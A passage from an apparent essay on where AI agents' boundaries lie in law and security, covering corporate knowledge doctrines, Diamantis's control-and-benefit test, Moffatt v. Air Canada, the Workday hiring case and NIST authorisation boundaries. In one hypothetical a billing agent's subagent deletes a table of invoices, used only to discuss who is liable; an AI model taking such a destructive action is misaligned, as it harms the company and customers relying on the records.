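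The billing agent's subagents have no shared past of this kind, since each exists for only one task. Any transactive memory would have to be in the main agent's notes, perhaps as a line recording that one type of subagent is good at searching code but misses dates in configuration files. The company could test such a line by swapping it with the line for another type of subagent. If the main agent then gave searches to the wrong subagents and its edits got worse, the notes would have the same role in the group as the sheet of paper had for the people building radios.

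## Company practice: databases, chatbots and system boundaries

A court deciding who pays for a mistake cannot leave an agent's boundary undecided, as researchers can. Like the crews that Hutchins studied, a company works through people, records and equipment, each of which holds part of the information the company relies on. Suppose the billing company charges a customer a late fee they do not owe. Diamantis (2021) points out in *Algorithms Acting Badly* that most legal liability requires both a harmful act and a culpable state of mind. The law therefore needs one rule for what a company knows and another for what it does.

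### What a company knows

The older rules treat the knowledge of certain people as the company's. Under the *identification doctrine*, a company knows what its "directing mind and will" knows, usually meaning its most senior people. The broader *collective knowledge* doctrine lets a court pool what different employees know. Suppose one clerk at the billing company knows that a customer's contract allows 45 days to pay, and another knows that the invoices demand payment in 30. Neither knows that the company is charging late fees too early. The company may still know it under the collective knowledge doctrine, but under the identification doctrine it doesn't unless a director does.

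Both doctrines count only what people know. The company database might contain the contract and the invoices, and the billing agent could compare them in seconds even if no employee had read either. Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, proposes a measure that would take such records and tools into account. It starts from the thesis that a mind can include records outside the head. Under this measure, a company knows a fact to the degree that its best procedure would establish that fact quickly and reliably.

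A procedure can have three stages: retrieving documents, generating an answer from them with a language model, and verifying the answer. If errors at each stage are independent, with rates e₁, e₂ and e₃, then

total error = 1 − (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)(1 − e₃).

If the procedure takes time T on average, its score is

score = 1/(1 + T/T₀) × (1 − total error),

where T₀ is a reference time that suits the context. The first factor is close to 1 for an almost instant answer and falls to one half when the procedure takes as long as the reference time. The company's score for a fact is the highest that any of its available procedures achieves. It counts as knowing the fact if this score reaches a threshold, which depends on what is at stake and on the legal standard.

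Suppose the billing company can check the customer's payment terms by using a fast but imperfect index or by having a clerk search the paper archive.

| | Fast index | Archive search |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 2 seconds | 30 minutes |
| Retrieval, generation and verification errors | 5%, 4%, 3% | 1%, 0%, 0% |
| Total error | 11.5% | 1% |
| Score if the reference time is 10 seconds | 0.74 | 0.005 |
| Score if the reference time is 8 hours | 0.88 | 0.93 |

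With a threshold of 0.7, the company knows the payment terms at either reference time if it has the index, but only at the longer one if it doesn't, so the court's choice of time would then decide the matter. Eight hours seems reasonable when a clerk is answering a complaint, and ten seconds when software is about to issue an invoice. But it matters a great deal who chooses the reference time, because a company should not be able to disclaim knowledge of its own contracts by arguing for a short one.

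Perrier uses the score to reinterpret several legal categories. A company has *actual knowledge* only if it has run a procedure that scores well enough. If such a procedure was available but nobody ran it, the company has *constructive knowledge*, and the law treats it as knowing what it should have found out. *Wilful blindness* is deliberately avoiding an easy and reliable check, as when a manager who suspects illegal payments tells staff not to run a query that would take seconds. Perrier is in one respect more cautious than Clark and Chalmers, whose philosophy underlies this approach. They say that Otto believes the museum's address before he opens his notebook, whereas Perrier's company has no actual knowledge until it has looked.

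One of Perrier's examples misapplies the score. A manufacturer's monitoring software finds that 0.1% of its medical devices are failing, twice the permitted rate, and Perrier says the claim that the devices are safe therefore gets a low score. But the formula contains only time and error, so fast and accurate software scores highly whether or not it finds that the devices are safe. The score measures how well the company can check a claim, and the company still has to run the check to learn whether the claim is true.

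The proposal has had only toy tests. Perrier invented two companies with the same 62 documents and asked each four questions, using a threshold of 0.7 and simulated search times. One company searched for keywords, while the other searched by meaning and had a language model check the results. On two questions, the keyword search missed documents that used euphemisms, such as "market harmony" for price fixing, and scored zero. On another, both companies found the answer without error, but the keyword search took 5.9 seconds and scored 0.63, while the other took 2.06 seconds and scored 0.83. The first company fell below the threshold, and so did not count as knowing an answer it had found correctly, because its search took about four seconds longer. The scores imply a reference time of ten seconds, which is hard to defend as a legal standard. Even at the faster company's speed, an error rate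 above about 15% in the checking stage would bring the score below the threshold.

The formula also needs a boundary before anyone can use it. Web search can find the date library's manual about as quickly as the index finds a contract, so if speed and accuracy were enough, the company would count as knowing much of the web. Perrier avoids this by counting only information held by the company's people and systems, and software that works under its control. The score measures how well the company can use its stores, but a separate rule has to determine which stores are its own.

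### Control and benefit

Diamantis offers a rule of this kind for a company's acts, based on which company has the power to prevent harm from an algorithm. The relevant powers are to design the algorithm, modify it, override its decisions and shut it down. No single power is decisive, and a company can have one indirectly, for instance through its influence over a supplier. More than one company may have enough control to meet this test. Ownership alone would be a poor guide, because one company may design an algorithm, a second own it, a third use it, a fourth own the hardware and a fifth monitor and update it.

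If control were the only test, companies would be responsible for too much. A social media company can change its platform or take it down, but Diamantis thinks it would be unfair to treat every offensive message users send as the company's own act.

A test based only on benefit would also be too broad. Diamantis cites an estimate that the average user values internet search at $17,500, while estimates of what Google earns from each user range from about $10 to $359. Users therefore get most of the benefit, but they can't stop a search engine from misusing personal data.

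Diamantis therefore requires both substantial control and substantial benefit. In a shorter account of the proposal, Diamantis (2020) explains that holding a company liable for an algorithm it doesn't benefit from would be unfair, and that liability would be unproductive if the company didn't control the algorithm, because it could not fix it. Employment law already works roughly this way, since employers are liable for what employees do within the scope of their jobs and with the intent to benefit the employer.

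Two deaths show how the rule would work. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian. Uber had designed the driving system, monitored and modified it, and could override it or take it off the road. It also stood to gain from the system, so Diamantis would treat the collision as Uber's act. In 2015, a robot in a car-parts factory killed Wanda Holbrook, who worked there. Her employer benefited from the robot but does not seem to have designed it, and Diamantis could not establish whether the employer could modify or stop it. If the employer could not, the death would be better attributed to the robot's maker or the company that maintained it.

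This rule covers only acts, so a court would still need an account of the company's state of mind. It also differs from Perrier's score, which depends on what a company can find out rather than what it can prevent. If the billing agent's subagent deletes a table of invoices, the deletion is the company's act, because the company could have withheld permission to delete and it profits from the agent's work. Under Perrier's test, the company should also have known about the risk if a two-second check of the settings would have revealed it. The model's provider may share responsibility for the act, because it designed the model, can change it and earns fees from its use. In a later article, *Employed Algorithms*, Diamantis proposes that a company should be liable for an algorithm it controls and benefits from as it would be for a human employee.

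Arbel and colleagues raised the question of which AI caused a harm. Diamantis's rule can often make it unnecessary to answer. If one company controls and benefits from both the main agent and the subagent, it is responsible for the deletion whether they count as one agent or two. The distinction matters more if different companies run them.

### The airline's chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the reply linked to a page where the airline stated that it did not accept requests after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets for a total of 1,630.36 Canadian dollars, applied for a partial refund and did not get one.

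In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case in British Columbia, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The Civil Resolution Tribunal said the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". It called this "a remarkable submission" and rejected it. The tribunal found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. It ordered Air Canada to pay $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

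The tribunal reached this conclusion without knowing how the chatbot worked, because Air Canada had provided no information about it. The tribunal did not ask whether the chatbot chose its answers, what it stored or which other systems it used. A chatbot could pass every behavioural test for being a distinct agent and still count as part of the airline's website when a tribunal decides who is liable.

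Because the claim against Air Canada was for negligent misrepresentation, the airline's responsibility for the chatbot was not enough to make it liable for a wrong answer. The tribunal also had to find that the airline had not taken reasonable care and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer. It saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another. The decision carries little weight as a precedent, but its reasoning applies readily to the billing agent. If the agent puts a wrong due date on an invoice, the company can't reasonably tell the customer to claim the money from the agent.

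### Hiring software and the employer's agent

American disputes about hiring have raised a harder question, because one company makes the software and another uses it. In law, an *agent* is someone who acts on another's behalf and under the other's control. Federal law against job discrimination applies to employers and their agents. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) describes the case of Derek Mobley, who applied for more than a hundred jobs through a screening platform run by the software company Workday. Every application failed, often within minutes. Mobley sued Workday instead of the employers.

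In July 2024, a federal judge let part of Mobley's case against Workday proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. According to the complaint, Workday's software did more than apply the employers' criteria, because it recommended some applicants and rejected others. The judge contrasted this with an employer using a spreadsheet to sort workers by age, where the spreadsheet's maker supplies a tool and the employer makes the decision. In May 2025, the judge allowed the age discrimination claim to go forward on behalf of other applicants nationwide. Neither ruling established that Workday discriminated against anyone.

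Under this theory, the agent is Workday rather than its software. California adopted a similar rule in October 2025. Its employment regulations define an employer's agent as a person who performs a function employers traditionally perform, including through an automated decision system. A company that screens applicants for an employer cannot avoid this definition by having software do the screening.

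Chang argues that whether the company supplying a recommendation is an agent depends on how much weight its software has in the decision. The company is an agent if recruiters almost always follow the recommendation, because their formal right to ignore it then makes little difference, but not if they treat it as one consideration among several. An experimenter could test the software's weight by giving recruiters 100 applications with its scores, and similar recruiters the same applications with the scores reversed. If nearly all the decisions reversed too, the software would in effect be deciding.

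This resembles the perturbation tests of an agent's notes, so the law does sometimes make responsibility depend on behaviour. A court order of July 2025 also relied on what the software did rather than on its history. It covered features from HiredScore, a business that Workday had acquired in 2024, because they scored, sorted or screened applicants. Workday had argued that the features ran on a separate platform.

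Control is a harder point for this theory, because an employer cannot inspect Workday's scoring rules or direct them from moment to moment. Chang replies that the employer can still cancel the contract, turn off features, audit the results or override a decision, and that under the general American law of agency a right of control counts even if nobody uses it. An unused right to override can therefore help make one company the agent of another, even though it has no effect on which applicants get through. Such a right is far weaker than the absolute control that Sutton and Barto require.

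Chang also considers the theory's limits. A developer that merely publishes a model's weights is not the agent of an employer who downloads them, because neither has agreed that the developer will act for the employer. In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case over false information that ChatGPT gave a journalist. The journalist had written the prompt, read the answer and recognised within about 90 minutes that it was false. Applying the theory to this case, which was not about agency, Chang concludes that the journalist was still making the decisions.

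None of these disputes concerned software that works through a long task with its own tool calls, as the billing agent does. But delegation would matter for such software too. If another firm let the billing company's agent decide which of the firm's customers to charge late fees, the billing company would resemble Workday. It would be closer to the spreadsheet's maker if it only supplied a database of invoices.

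### The authorisation boundary

Before a United States federal agency can run an information system, a senior official has to accept the risks and authorise it. The *authorisation boundary* marks what the official is approving. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines it under *system boundary* as all the components to be authorised, excluding connected systems that have their own authorisation.

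Agencies have considerable freedom in choosing a system's components. They generally group components under the same direct management, where the same people have authority over the budget or operation. They also consider whether components serve the same purpose, need similar protection or run in the same environment. Boundaries that are too narrow leave the agency with more systems to manage separately, while a boundary that is too wide makes the risks harder to manage. Krakauer and colleagues' procedure for growing a boundary had no penalty for size, but here the administrative work of a larger system acts as one.

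The boundary can include people, procedures and buildings. If the system runs in a locked server room and the authorisation covers that room, the room's locks and access rules are inside the boundary. If the room protects many systems and another office is responsible for it, the agency can leave it outside the boundary and rely on that office's controls. The same door can therefore be inside one system's boundary and outside another's, although it protects both in the same way.

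An agency that leaves a cloud service outside its system's boundary is still responsible for using it. The agency reviews the provider's security evidence, asks for further protections or adds its own, and formally accepts the remaining risk to its operations. Under a draft guide from FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving cloud services, providers draw a wider boundary than under NIST's definition, which excludes separately authorised systems. The FedRAMP boundary includes internal and external services and accounts for all the federal data for which the cloud service is responsible.

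Suppose a federal agency ran the billing agent. The harness, notes file, database and billing code might be on the agency's servers and under the same management, so they could share one boundary. The model might run on the provider's servers under a separate authorisation, which would put it outside. This division is strange for explaining behaviour, because it includes a database that the agent only reads but excludes the model. It makes sense for security, because the agency can repair the database itself but has to ask the provider to repair the model.

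The division is risky if people mistake it for a description of how the system behaves. Experiments with different models and harnesses suggest that the agent may behave quite differently when the provider replaces the model, even though nothing inside the agency's boundary has changed. Agencies that approve outside services can specify events that trigger a new review, and a change of model should be one of them.

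NIST is still deciding how its guidance should apply to AI agents. In a notice in the Federal Register (2026), it asked for information on securing AI agent systems, with comments due by 9 March. In February, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that NIST planned to extend existing security frameworks to agents and examine whether agents needed new models. The agency is preparing separate sets of security controls for single agents and for systems of several agents, according to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. (The project's title said "AI" until October 2026, when NIST changed it to comply with an executive order.) As of 20 October, the only outline on the project's page was for predictive AI, not agents. Once the controls for agents exist, someone will have to decide whether a billing agent that starts its own subagent counts as a single agent or a system of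 several.

### When responsibility and behaviour diverge

The table compares how four components would fare if the model's provider had its own authorisation.

| Component | Role in the agent's behaviour | Control and benefit | Company's authorisation boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes file | The agent writes it and later acts on it | The company has both | Inside |
| Company database | The agent reads it but cannot change it | The company has both | Inside, if under the same management |
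| Rented model | It chooses the agent's actions | The company and the provider each have some of both | Outside |
| Date library's manual | The agent reads it but cannot change it | The company benefits but has no control | Outside |

The database and the manual play the same role in the agent's behaviour, but the company is responsible only for the database, because it can correct a wrong payment term there. The model affects the agent's behaviour more than either, yet another company has much of the power to change it. Legal and security boundaries show who can prevent a problem, who gains from the activity and who has accepted the risk, but they are weak evidence about which components work together as one agent.

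Responsibility can also change while behaviour stays the same. If the company moved its notes to another firm's storage service, the agent could still read the same lines and make the same edits. But the notes might now be outside the authorisation boundary, and the other firm would also be able to alter or delete them. If the company instead kept its notes where they were and rented a different model from the same provider, the agent might make different edits, but the same two companies would still be responsible for them.
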